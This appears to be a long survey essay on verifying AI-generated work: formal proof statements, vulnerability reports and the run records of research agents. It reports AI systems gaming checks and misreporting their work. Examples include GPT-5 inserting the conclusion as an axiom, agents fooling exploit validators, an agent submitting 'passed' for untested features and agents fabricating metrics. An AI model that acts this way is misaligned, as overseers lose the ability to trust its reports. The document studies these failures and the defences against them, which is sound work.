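Many commercial systems write their own formal statements, whereas a benchmark gives every prover the same one. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, can take a problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the translated statement. Harmonic's product page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, advertises "Every output backed by a machine-checked proof." This can be true even if many of the theorems don't match the problems they were meant to translate.

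In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), the mathematician Igor Rivin, posting as igorrivin, tested Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete proof that compiled for 97.6% of them, but the formal statement was correct for only 67.3%. One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, using both pans of the scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out that it is the only one. In two other examples, it proved some supporting results but never stated the main theorem, an omission that anyone who opened the file could have noticed.

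The exact figures deserve little trust. Rivin published them in a note that promotes his own competing system, which he scores at 97.4%. He doesn't explain in the note who judged the statements. *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a smaller test from three days earlier, in which the judge was a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a fifth of the input problems were corrupted. GPT-5.4 scored 38.3% in that test and 85.2% in the later one. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because the earlier test counted 122 missing answers as failures, and the judge passed 85 of the 100 answers that GPT-5.4 returned.

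The gap between valid proofs and correct statements is still believable, because the examples are specific and anyone can check them. Rivin's earlier work also shows how easy the gap is to miss. In January, his *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026) reported "100% verification success" for Aristotle on 80 problems from the same book, counting proofs that compiled as successes.

Experts make this mistake too. The mathematician Terence Tao helps run a project to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common primes are, and related results. The project needed an inequality, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, proved the Lean version very quickly. Somebody then noticed that the Lean statement was wrong. It contained *n*^(3/2), but Lean used whole-number division, in which 3/2 is 1, so the term was just *n*. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) explains that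 GitHub Copilot had written the statement and that Tao had not reviewed it carefully enough because it compiled and "looked" right.

Tao points out that a human working on the proof might have found it suspiciously easy, while an automated prover just finishes it. He considers the incident a minor delay, and he is right for this inequality because it was a step towards a larger theorem, so the mistake would have surfaced when somebody tried to use the result. A mistake in the statement of a final theorem would not surface this way, because no later proof depends on it.

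### Whether models bend the premises

The errors so far look like honest mistakes. But a model that also has to produce a proof has an incentive to choose a translation that makes the proof easy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests for this. It uses the term "formalization gaming" for unfaithful translations that let a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not, regardless of the model's intentions.

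One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic puzzles written in English. A simple puzzle would state that the cat is blue and that anything blue is nice, then ask whether the cat is nice. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or refute it. This makes cheating hard for a verifier to detect. Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes cheating in ordinary mathematics, but it doesn't help here because every premise is an axiom and an invented one looks like the rest.

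In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer. In the "directed" condition, it had to prove a specified answer or report failure, and it attempted each puzzle twice, once for each answer. A faithful translation should allow at most one of the two proofs. The "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In all three conditions, the model could write the translation and the proof together.

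Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these conditions. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the specified answer. When they gave a wrong definite answer, 77% of the translations were faithful. The hint may have had some effect. In the nudged condition, 35% of the wrong answers had unfaithful translations, compared with 16% in the other two conditions combined, but those are only 17 and 12 cases.

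In a fourth condition, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received them in a new step, with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of those, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at this stage, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one puzzle, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics takes a rule that isn't in the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", which is the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Its written reasoning had included a remark that this reading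 would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, though it then reported the answer as uncertain.

A program can catch GPT-5's failure by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1's failure is harder to catch because the files match. Both models date from 2025, so current models may fail at different rates, but the two failures need different remedies in any model.

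### Having a person write or read the statement

The obvious remedy is for a person to take responsibility for the statement. This is usually feasible, because a statement is far shorter than its proof and many faults can be spotted without special skill. For example, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a textbook that AI agents had translated into Lean, found that the agents had turned a theorem about matrices of any size *n* into seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to 7.

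Reading is less reliable for faults like Tao's, where the text looks right but its meaning depends on which kind of division Lean uses. The definitions behind the statement may also be much longer than the statement itself.

A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by experienced proof engineers, gives another reason to write the statement by hand. The commenter describes writing top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are the commenter's own and "hopefully random". A random mistake may well make a theorem false or harder to prove, but a model rewarded for finished proofs is more likely to make mistakes that make the theorem easier.

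### Fixing the statement before the search

A person's careful statement of what must be proved doesn't help if the generator can change it later. The same essay describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test a sorting program that contained a deliberate bug. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it had passed.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that an instruction to leave the statement alone isn't enough, so a program such as comparator has to enforce it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the research group Epoch AI uses comparator. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them. Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures,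 a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, a model succeeds if it proves a conjecture's fixed statement or its negation. With one attempt and $300 for each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. By 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

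Fixing a statement in advance stops the generator from changing it, but the statement may still be wrong. In its announcement, Epoch AI acknowledged that its staff are not Lean experts and that the 18 new statements may contain errors. Even rare errors matter, because a prover is most likely to solve a conjecture that an error has made easy. For example, Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

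The Erdős benchmark has some protection against this. Since a model can prove either the statement or its negation, a badly misstated conjecture should be quick to prove or disprove, and most of the benchmark's conjectures weren't. Besides the benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and 56 of the conjectures remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. This is good evidence that those statements aren't trivial by accident, though one could still be a hard problem slightly different from the intended one.

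Some problems have no single correct translation. Erdős's problem 741 refers to "density" without specifying which kind. An AI agent in an earlier project disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower density version is still open. When Erdős's wording could be read in several ways, Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest one. That seems a sensible rule, but applying it takes a mathematician's judgment, which a kernel cannot check.

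### Searching for counterexamples

Detecting some faults requires no judgment. For example, a program may be able to find a counterexample to a false statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, and separately tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

Strong provers can do this for much harder statements. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on its prover, reports that the system went through several chapters of Tao's Lean textbook on analysis and found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a plasma physics project, Aristotle received 220 statements, proved 111 and disproved 28. The disproofs were the project's main way of catching errors. They took a median of 29 minutes, so this is a quick test to run before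 spending days on a proof.

A counterexample is excellent evidence because anyone can recheck it, but a search for counterexamples catches only false statements. It would miss the formula for great circles, the inequality without its second half, and the weighing theorem without uniqueness, because all three are true. A generator that selects for easy proofs will produce statements like these.

### Asking a model to compare the two versions

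Language models can at least attempt the remaining step, which is to compare the English statement with its Lean translation. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and passes a test of whether it has the same meaning as the original. The reliability of such a test depends on how well its judge compares the two meanings.

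Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems whose errors they already knew, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The models were worst at recognising when a translation had changed the logic of the problem, and better at noticing a missing condition. Rivin's earlier test contains a different kind of false alarm, in which the judge marked a translation as only partly correct although the write-up describes it as mathematically equivalent to the original.

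Judges also miss errors. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's decisions by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. It also missed DeepSeek-R1's Olympic premise, and in another puzzle it accepted DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests. For now, a model judge is most useful for deciding which statements a person should read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running the mechanical checks, then a model, and leaving the final decision to a human. A person still has to read the statement of an important theorem even if the model finds no problem, because a faulty translation that the judge accepts looks the same as a correct one.

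## Security flaws shown by a program that triggers them

Few programs come with a formal statement of what they must never do, so a proof checker usually can't verify a claim that one of them has a security flaw. But if the flaw is real, somebody can usually write an input that triggers it, and anyone else can run the program on that input to check. Maintainers of free software have come to value this evidence because language models let people produce a well-written description of a flaw with almost no effort.

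### The curl project's false reports

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its creator and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, with rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. According to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), the report looked credible and included a demonstration program, details of the test set-up and output from GDB, a debugger that shows the state of a program when it crashes. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake.

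Debugger output normally persuades a maintainer because it records what a machine did. Here it was only text from the reporter, who could have made it up, so it was part of the justification that needed checking. Searching curl's source code for the function's name would have exposed the report in seconds, but only if someone had doubted that the function existed. Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time on the report.

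Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes how much time curl's security team spent on reports. Each report occupied three or four members for between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, so a single false report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. By early July, about 20% of the year's submissions were obvious "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, compared with about one in six in earlier years.

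Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts. He finally ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, in what he called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). These measures targeted the reporters and their motives but did not make false reports easier to recognise.

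### Better reports from better models

The false reports then mostly stopped. By April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, almost all of them written with AI. The team was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as good as before AI. The end of the bounty may have helped, but in early February Stenberg had seen little sign of a difference, so better models are probably the main reason. In August, however, he banned a researcher whose AI had apparently misled him, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*.

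In May, curl received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but he also wrote that AI tools in general find flaws much better than older code analysers.

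This is a weak test of Mythos, because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and left fewer flaws to find. It is more informative about what "confirmed" meant. According to the scan's notes on method, every finding was "re-verified by direct source inspection", which means that the model confirmed its own claims by rereading the code.

A review in June had a similar yield. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg described the review in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, his team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

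In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl, found with the company's new OSS Scanner, that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a packaged test environment in which anyone could reproduce the error. The blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* records that the curl team confirmed the error within hours. They rated it one of curl's worst flaws in a long time.

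### Evidence that ordinary code can check

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who builds hacking agents at the company XBOW, proposed a general version of this approach at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. In the slides for his talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, he observes that models approve many false findings when asked whether a flaw is real. Letting the model run commands doesn't solve this problem. In one of his examples, an agent made a mistake with quotation marks and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

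His rule is that the model must supply evidence and ordinary code, with no AI in it, must validate it. The simplest evidence is a secret string. Before the test, the testers generate a random string and plant it somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to reach, such as a file on the server or a private field in another user's profile. If the agent returns the string, it got in. The validator only compares two strings, so it requires no security knowledge and doesn't rely on the agent's account of the attack. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so it is practically impossible to guess.

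Finding the string proves that the agent obtained the secret, but not that it used a flaw to do so. Dolan-Gavitt warns testers to change the default passwords on their test applications, because otherwise many of the "solves" come from agents that log in as the administrator. The method also works only for flaws that leak information. A flaw that lets a stranger delete someone's account, for example, may not reveal any secret.

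It also needs access to the target, which a tester working on somebody else's website doesn't have. In that case the validator checks for a visible effect. For example, to demonstrate cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a particular message pops up on the target's site.

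Dolan-Gavitt's agents fooled this validator three times by producing the effect it checks for on a site that didn't have the flaw. The first time, the validator didn't check what type of address it was opening, and an agent supplied one that produced the message by itself. The second time, the team had switched off the browser rule that keeps websites separate from one another. The third time, a relaxed version of the check accepted a line in the browser's log in place of a pop-up. Dolan-Gavitt notes that "cheating is easier than finding 0day," meaning a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

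A stricter validator will also miss more real flaws. Suppose an agent claims it can read any file on a server. The validator could require a request that returns a standard system file, but the agent's own computer probably has a similar file, so a mix-up like the one with the password file could pass. Or it could require a script that fetches any file the validator specifies. Dolan-Gavitt expects this test to accept fewer false claims but reject more real flaws, presumably because some flaws expose only certain files. Each type of flaw requires its own trade-off between soundness and completeness.

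The approach worked at scale. His team planted strings in web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and had agents attack the applications. By the time of the talk, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting, because the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

### Memory errors

Programs written in C or C++, such as curl, can read or write memory they shouldn't, often with no visible effect. A *sanitizer* is a memory-error detector built into the compiler. It adds checks around risky operations and stops the program with an error report when a check fails.

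When the verifier uses a sanitizer, the generator supplies only the input. The verifier runs the program on that input and gets the error report from its own machine, so the generator cannot use a forged debugger session as evidence. The components that must be trusted are the compiler with its sanitizer, the computer, and the copy of the program under test, which must be the real one.

An input that triggers a flaw shows that the flaw exists, but failing to find such an input doesn't show that the code has no flaws. The Mythos scan of curl covered its HTTP/2 code and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Four months later, Tong reported the memory error in that code. The faulty code may have been added after the scan, but even if it was already there, the clean result couldn't have ruled out the error.

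### Why a fairly accurate judge isn't enough

Dolan-Gavitt's main argument against using a model as the judge is that real flaws are rare among the things an agent might suspect, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false reports can outnumber true ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent produces 100,000 candidate flaws and 1 in 1,000 is real. One verifier, a model judge, accepts 95% of the real flaws and 5% of the false candidates. The other, a validator, accepts the same 95% of the real flaws but only 0.01% of the false candidates.

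| | Model judge | Strict validator |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws accepted, out of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| False candidates accepted, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | about 10 |
| Share of accepted claims that are real | about 2% | about 90% |

Making the judge better at recognising real flaws hardly helps. Even if it caught all 100 of them, about 98% of the claims it accepted would still be false. But if a strict validator missed half of the real flaws, about 83% of the claims it accepted would still be true. For a maintainer with three hours a week, the rate of false acceptances matters far more than the number of missed flaws.

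Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false claim will be accepted. Dolan-Gavitt's team attacked each application 100 times for each type of flaw. If every attempt on an application without the flaw ended in a false claim, and the judge's mistakes were independent, a judge with a 5% error rate would accept at least one of the 100 claims more than 99% of the time. The strict validator would do so about 1% of the time.

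The illustration favors the strict validator by treating its mistakes as random. An agent that discovers a gap in the validator can use it on every target, as the browser cheats show. An error rate of 0.01% measured before the discovery would then be of very little use for predicting later mistakes.

If 15% of candidates were real instead, about the rate among the reports curl received this spring, the same model judge would be right about 77% of the time. So checking with ordinary code is most valuable where agents produce many unfiltered suspicions, and less valuable where somebody has already removed the bad ones. Dolan-Gavitt expected that models might one day be able to validate their own findings.

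### Running the program before and after the fix

A crash shows that something is wrong, but the cause may not be the flaw that the generator described. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to connect the crash to the described flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, all of which the projects have since tried to fix. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert takes about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

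The verifier takes much less time. It runs the input on two versions of the program, both with a sanitizer:

1. On the version from before the fix, the input must cause a crash.
2. On the version from after the fix, the same input must not cause a crash.

Suppose the description is of a missing length check in an image decoder, but the agent's file crashes the code that reads colour settings. A verifier that looked only for a crash would accept the file. The second run, with the decoder repaired, exposes the mismatch because the other flaw is still there and the program crashes again. Comparing the two runs therefore ties the input to one flaw, which a crash alone doesn't do.

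This test is reliable only if the fix fully repairs the flaw in question and no other. If a fix repairs two flaws, an input that triggers the wrong one will pass, so Wang and colleagues removed cases in which the developers' notes described more than one repair. If a fix is incomplete, an input may trigger the right flaw and still crash the "fixed" program, and the benchmark then scores it as a failure. Inputs that fail the test can still be good evidence for other claims. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that crashed the later versions, they found 17 incomplete fixes and 10 previously unknown flaws.

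This test requires a fix, so it can't be used on a newly discovered flaw. When the flaw's location is already known, a verifier can instead compare the crash with the flaw's description. *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts an input if the sanitizer reports the expected type of crash in the expected place. This is weaker evidence that the input triggers the described flaw, because a program may crash far from the mistake that caused it. In the paper's example, a video program crashes while calculating the size of an object, but the cause is earlier code that treated one kind of object as another. A different mistake could cause a crash at the same line.

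### Crashes that only the test can cause

A crash that a verifier can reproduce may still be impossible in normal use. Many crashing inputs come from *fuzzing*, which means running code on huge numbers of random inputs. To reach code deep inside a library, testers write a small program called a harness that calls one internal function directly. The harness replaces the code that normally prepares the function's data, and it can prepare that data incorrectly.

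*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from libraw, a library for reading photographs. One of its functions expects a complete image object and uses it without checking. An AI-written harness passed it a block of random bytes, which could be too short to hold such an object, so the function read past the end and crashed. The sanitizer correctly reported a memory error. But if every real caller passes a complete image object, no photograph could cause that error, and the fault is in the harness.

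Amusuo and colleagues tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google system in which language models write the fuzzing harnesses, on 1,555 functions. It produced 4,835 crashes, 70% of which were counted as false positives. They then added an agent that reads the code calling each function and judges whether the crash could happen when the program starts from its normal entry point. This cut reported crashes by 57% to 61%. That saves maintainers a lot of work, but the filter relies on a language model's judgment, so it may have removed some crashes caused by real flaws.

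Another option is to require a second demonstration. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes a process in which a crash must pass an inspection of the code on its path and then occur in two settings. The testers first run the input through the original harness several times and check that the program fails in the same place each time. Then they must reproduce the crash without the harness, using either the library's own command-line program or a program of about 30 lines that calls only the library's public functions. They drop any crash that occurs only in the harness.

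This second demonstration is better evidence than a model's opinion about the callers, and a maintainer can repeat it, but it is slower. FuzzingBrain reports that the whole process takes 5 to 60 minutes per crash, and one night of fuzzing can produce tens of thousands of crashes, though most are duplicates.

### Protections that nobody promised

One of FuzzingBrain's findings passed both of these checks but was still rejected. It was a memory error in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and it occurred both inside and outside the harness. But triggering it required control over a file in which V8 saves its internal state, and the V8 team's published policy excludes attacks that start with such control.

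FuzzingBrain's third gate is meant to catch such cases. For each library, the testers keep a list of the inputs that the maintainers trust and the types of crash that the maintainers don't consider vulnerabilities. Every rule in the list must cite a specific document or statement from the maintainers, so the testers can't invent exclusions or promises. FuzzingBrain had no list for V8 at the time.

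Whether a crash counts as a flaw in a library can depend on small details. FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data, tells its users to run a verification function on any untrusted data before reading it. If a program skips that step and crashes, the program is at fault, but if the data passes verification and the library then crashes, the library has a flaw. A sanitizer could produce the same report in both cases.

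Without such a rule, a model can supply both the demonstration and the security guarantee that it supposedly violates. A computer scientist with some security experience asked Claude to look for flaws in htmltree, a small script that displays the structure of a web page. Claude wrote an attack, ran it and reported success. The attack worked, but it assumed that the attacker controlled a setting that determines where the script's programming language finds its libraries. Anyone who controls that setting can already choose what code runs, so the attack gave the attacker no new abilities.

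When told to try harder, Claude reported a second vulnerability. It described one of htmltree's options as a security control that stops the script from following links to other files, and it demonstrated a way around this control. The demonstration again did what Claude had predicted, but according to the manual, the option only tests whether something is an ordinary file and is not a security control. The demonstration was like a valid proof of the wrong statement. Reading the manual exposed the mistake, which running the attack again would not have done.

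Newer tools make such errors less often, but they still often report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them. Stenberg's team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing. Three others weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

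Part of that gap comes from the project's standards, which had recently become stricter. Stenberg wants to reject more of the flaws that depend on combinations of options no real application would use, even when the demonstration works. He also points out that human reporters are bad at judging severity. Since 26 October, the curl team has handled claims of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can dispute its verdicts. The team needed several days to reach its first verdicts on the 45 reports. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the reports.

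## Research agents that must produce run records

Repeating an experiment may take days of computer time, while rerunning a crashing input takes seconds. People who check a research agent, a model that runs experiments and writes them up, therefore usually rely on the records of its runs. Those records often don't support the write-up. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes agents that mark a task as done without saving any files, or that report 94.3% accuracy when their metrics file contains 76.2%.

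The problem persists in models newer than those of 2025. For the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work that the agent never did and numbers that contradicted its records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, broke these results down by agent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six of the nine agents had none pass. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had an Anthropic model regrade 30 of the papers, OpenAI's agents still did better than the others. Many of the failures look minor, such as a paper that claims 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320.

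### A contract before the run

Chen's system, EviBound, lets a result into the final report only if an experiment log supports it. The log is kept in MLflow, an open-source program for tracking machine-learning runs. MLflow stores each run's measurements (metrics), output files and status, such as FINISHED, under the run's identifier.

Before any code runs, the agent writes an *evidence contract*, which lists what must exist afterwards for the task to count as done. Chen's example, a contract for training an image model, requires a run identifier, three files (the model, its metrics and the training log), the status FINISHED, and metrics showing an error score between 0 and 5 and at least one completed round of training.

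An *approval gate* then rejects a contract as uncheckable if a field is missing, a metric has no type, the list of files is empty, or the run identifier is a placeholder such as "TBD". Three AI agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. The research agent gets up to two attempts to correct a rejected contract. It can supply a real run identifier by opening the run in MLflow before starting the work.

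After the run, a *verification gate* made of ordinary code does the following:

1. Look up the contract's run identifier in MLflow. Reject the claim if the run doesn't exist or MLflow doesn't respond.
2. Reject the claim if the run's status is not FINISHED.
3. List the files stored under the run. Reject the claim if any file in the contract is missing.
4. If the contract requires metrics, reject the claim if one is missing or outside its range.
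5. Otherwise, accept the claim.

The gate fails closed when MLflow is down, which is good design. The metric check is weaker because it is optional. In Chen's pseudocode, it runs only if the contract has a field called "required_metrics", but the example contract calls that field "metrics". A program that followed both exactly would skip the check and accept the claim.

Even when the check runs, it compares the logged metric with the contract's range, not with the number in the report. Suppose the contract requires an accuracy above 70%. A run that logged 76.2% would pass, and nothing in the algorithm would stop the agent from reporting 94.3%.

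The retry rules also give the agent some leeway. If files are missing, it can log them again or recreate the run identifier. If a metric is out of range, EviBound sends the task back for "contract refinement", on the assumption that the criteria were too strict or badly specified. That assumption will sometimes be right, but the rule also allows criteria to be changed because a result failed to meet them.

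### What eight tasks can show

Chen compared three set-ups on eight tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in all of them.

| Set-up | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prompts to reflect and self-criticise, no gates | 8 of 8 claims unsupported |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 tasks failed verification |
| Both gates | 7 tasks verified, 1 blocked before it ran |

Chen calls these failure rates of 100%, 25% and 0%, and argues that one attempt at each task is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The lookup does give the same answer every time, but the language model may log its work properly on one attempt and not on the next. Chen also designed both the system and the tasks, so eight successes would be weak evidence about other people's experiments even if the comparison were fair.

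The test was probably unfair to the first set-up, where logging to MLflow was optional but a claim without an MLflow run still counted as a "hallucination". An agent that trained its model correctly and saved the results in an ordinary folder would have failed. The agent in this set-up presumably did some work, since it spent 24 minutes on the eight tasks, compared with 26 for the full system, but Chen doesn't report whether any of its results were wrong.

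The 25% figure doesn't match Chen's own definition of a hallucination, which is a task that the system marks as verified although its evidence fails. In one of the two failed tasks, the agent promised eight metrics but logged five. In the other, it gave a placeholder identifier and did not save its files. The verification gate correctly rejected both claims, so even without the approval gate, no unsupported claim got through. Adding the approval gate reduced wasted computing time somewhat, but it also blocked a chart-export task that the system had completed and verified without it.

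The paper's own records are inconsistent in places. The verification-only system has five verified tasks in one table and six in another. Task T03 is loading a set of photographs in one section, training on handwritten digits in another, and recovering from an import error in the appendix. Chen promises to release the logs on publication, but the sample log entry in the paper gives the run's location as "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself, so no one else can use it to find the run.

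*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) is a larger test of the same idea and gives it modest support. The system admits a claim to a paper only when the files listed in the claim's evidence contract exist. Across 16 analysis tasks, each run three times per set-up, the share of unsupported claims was 8.43 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting, a relative cut of 63%. With so few tasks, this could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.08), and an earlier version of the study, with 225 runs, found no effect from the gate. The audit also counted a sentence as supported if it referred to a file, table or number that existed in the workspace, so an agent could improve its score by citing more files without being right more often.

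### A log that the agent writes

The agent writes the code that logs to MLflow, so it could pass every check in the verification gate without training a model. In a few lines, it could open a run, record an accuracy of 94.3%, save an empty file under the model's name, and mark the run as finished. Chen describes the gate as tamper-resistant because "You can't fake a run_id without actually logging to MLflow", but this only establishes that a record exists. The verifier still has to trust the generator for the numbers in it, as curl's maintainers did when they read the forged debugger session.

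Agents have also fabricated evidence. In *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, an agent submitted "passed" as evidence for features it had never tested. The fix made it impossible to submit evidence without running the tests. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining results from earlier studies and couldn't read the tables in one of them. It wrote made-up but plausible averages into its code, then ran a real statistical analysis on them. That run would have finished normally and produced all the expected files.

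Such invention seems to be rare in that study, but older agents often used data that wasn't real. *MLR-Bench* (2025) reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) takes this to mean that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced results from unverified synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. But the reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) read all the code that agents had committed in two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. They were surprised that the agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results.

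Numbers that appear in the run records but refer to something else are a bigger problem for a gate like EviBound's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark papers by hand and found 53 that the records didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files with a different meaning. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum circuit uses, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. A verifier that only checks whether the reported value appears anywhere in the files accepts between 87% and 95% of unsupported numbers.

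Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then tries slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if none of them matches equally well. Human labels agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. It certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, but most of the others were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number rather than a sign of misconduct.

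Rerunning the analysis is better still when practical. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) must keep append-only records, commit their plans before the experiments, and provide a single command that regenerates every reported number without calling a model. A verifier can run this command to compute the numbers on its own machine, but if the data were made up, each run would reproduce the same wrong answer.

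### Evidence for one exact version

An accurate record can also go out of date if an agent edits its program after a test, because the result describes the earlier version. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem at MewDesign, a company whose coding agents work on its commercial design product. They tie each approval and test result to a specific commit, a version of the code saved in the version-control program Git. When the commit changes, the old approval and evidence expire, however small the edit.

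They describe one afternoon when this mattered. At 14:16 the system recorded that a change had passed its checks and was running in the test environment. At 14:59 a review led to a new commit, which cancelled the earlier approval and results. The agents prepared a replacement, but at 15:56 the reviewing agent stopped because it found that the replacement's automated test results still referred to an earlier state of the code, so nobody had to decide whether the new version was close enough to the old one.

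Pang and colleagues also match each piece of evidence to the claim it can support. When a server accepts a request to install a new version, this shows only that the request arrived, so their system also checks which version is running and whether it works.

The design is sensible, but there is very little data behind it. The audit covers 50 records from three days. Five changes reached the test release stage; three went ahead and two stopped. There was no comparison group, the system's main designer did the audit, and the raw records are private. The agents also post through a human's GitHub account, so the name on a comment doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote it. Pang and colleagues note that this complicates their analysis. It could also affect approvals, since the system decides whether to trust an approval partly by who posted it.

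### Rules fixed before the evidence

EviBound's contract can change after a bad result. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) prevents this by fixing the standard before the agent sees any evidence. Its agents check existing records, rather than running experiments, against an organisation's requirements, which often allow several ways to reach the same conclusion.

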